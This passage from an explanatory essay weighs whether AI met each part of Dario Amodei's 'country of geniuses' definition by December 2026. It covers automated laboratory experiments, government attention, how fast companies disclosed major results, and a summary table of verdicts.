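Language models could direct simple experiments well before Amodei spoke to Patel. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4. It looked up how to carry out two well-known chemical reactions and wrote the code for a robot that mixed the ingredients. People moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

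OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026, about a week before the interview came out. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the laboratory's robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, it had cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and helped improve the procedures.

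Amodei's definition requires only that the AI can control equipment through a computer, so GPT-5 already met this part when he made the forecast. Protein mixtures are unusually well suited to automated experiments, though, because robots can test hundreds of them at once and measure the results.

### Whether everyone knows

Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. By late November, Washington was paying attention to AI. Amodei mentions a White House accord on superintelligence and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But governments can prepare for something before it arrives, and no prominent person appears to have announced that the country of geniuses existed.

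Amodei himself did not say that the "country of geniuses" had arrived. In June, he still wrote about it as something to come. His strongest statement came in November, when he wrote that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". This describes an ongoing process, and he called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

OpenAI was similarly careful when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. It wrote that AI had entered "the next period of AI progress", but called the proof "a snapshot in time" and "not a culmination". Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. He feared the rest of the process might follow very soon, but even in his comparison, the dangerous stage is still to come.

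A company could still be hiding something better. OpenAI's model was secret when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge had finished his proof four days before he released it. But OpenAI had started training its model only on 28 August, and the public learned about it on 8 September. Both companies revealed their most remarkable results within days, partly because rumors had begun to spread and rivals were working on the same problems. Outsiders wouldn't know about a longer secret that a company had kept, but these quick disclosures make it less likely that a company could put millions of geniuses to work without anyone noticing.

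By Amodei's test, the country of geniuses did not exist in early December 2026. The table shows how far AI met each part of his definition, with separate rows for the number of copies and their speed.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | AI has passed the best people in math and perhaps in programming. It writes badly, and nobody has shown Nobel-level work in biology or engineering. |
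| Uses everything a remote worker has, with more skill than the most capable humans | Partly met | AI beats ordinary people on short desktop tasks but makes too many mistakes on long ones. |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | One engineer can supervise a rewrite of half a million lines, but the best AI tested completed only 16% of freelance projects. |
| Controls physical equipment through a computer | Met | GPT-5 directed thousands of experiments in an automated laboratory. |
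| Runs as millions of copies | Not shown | The largest team OpenAI described had about 10,000 agents, although Anthropic's revenue would pay for roughly a million. |
| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | Met | The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 44 times as fast as a person types. |
| Copies work separately or together | Partly met | Companies run separate copies routinely. The Navier–Stokes agents cooperated, but staff pooled their insights and redirected them. |
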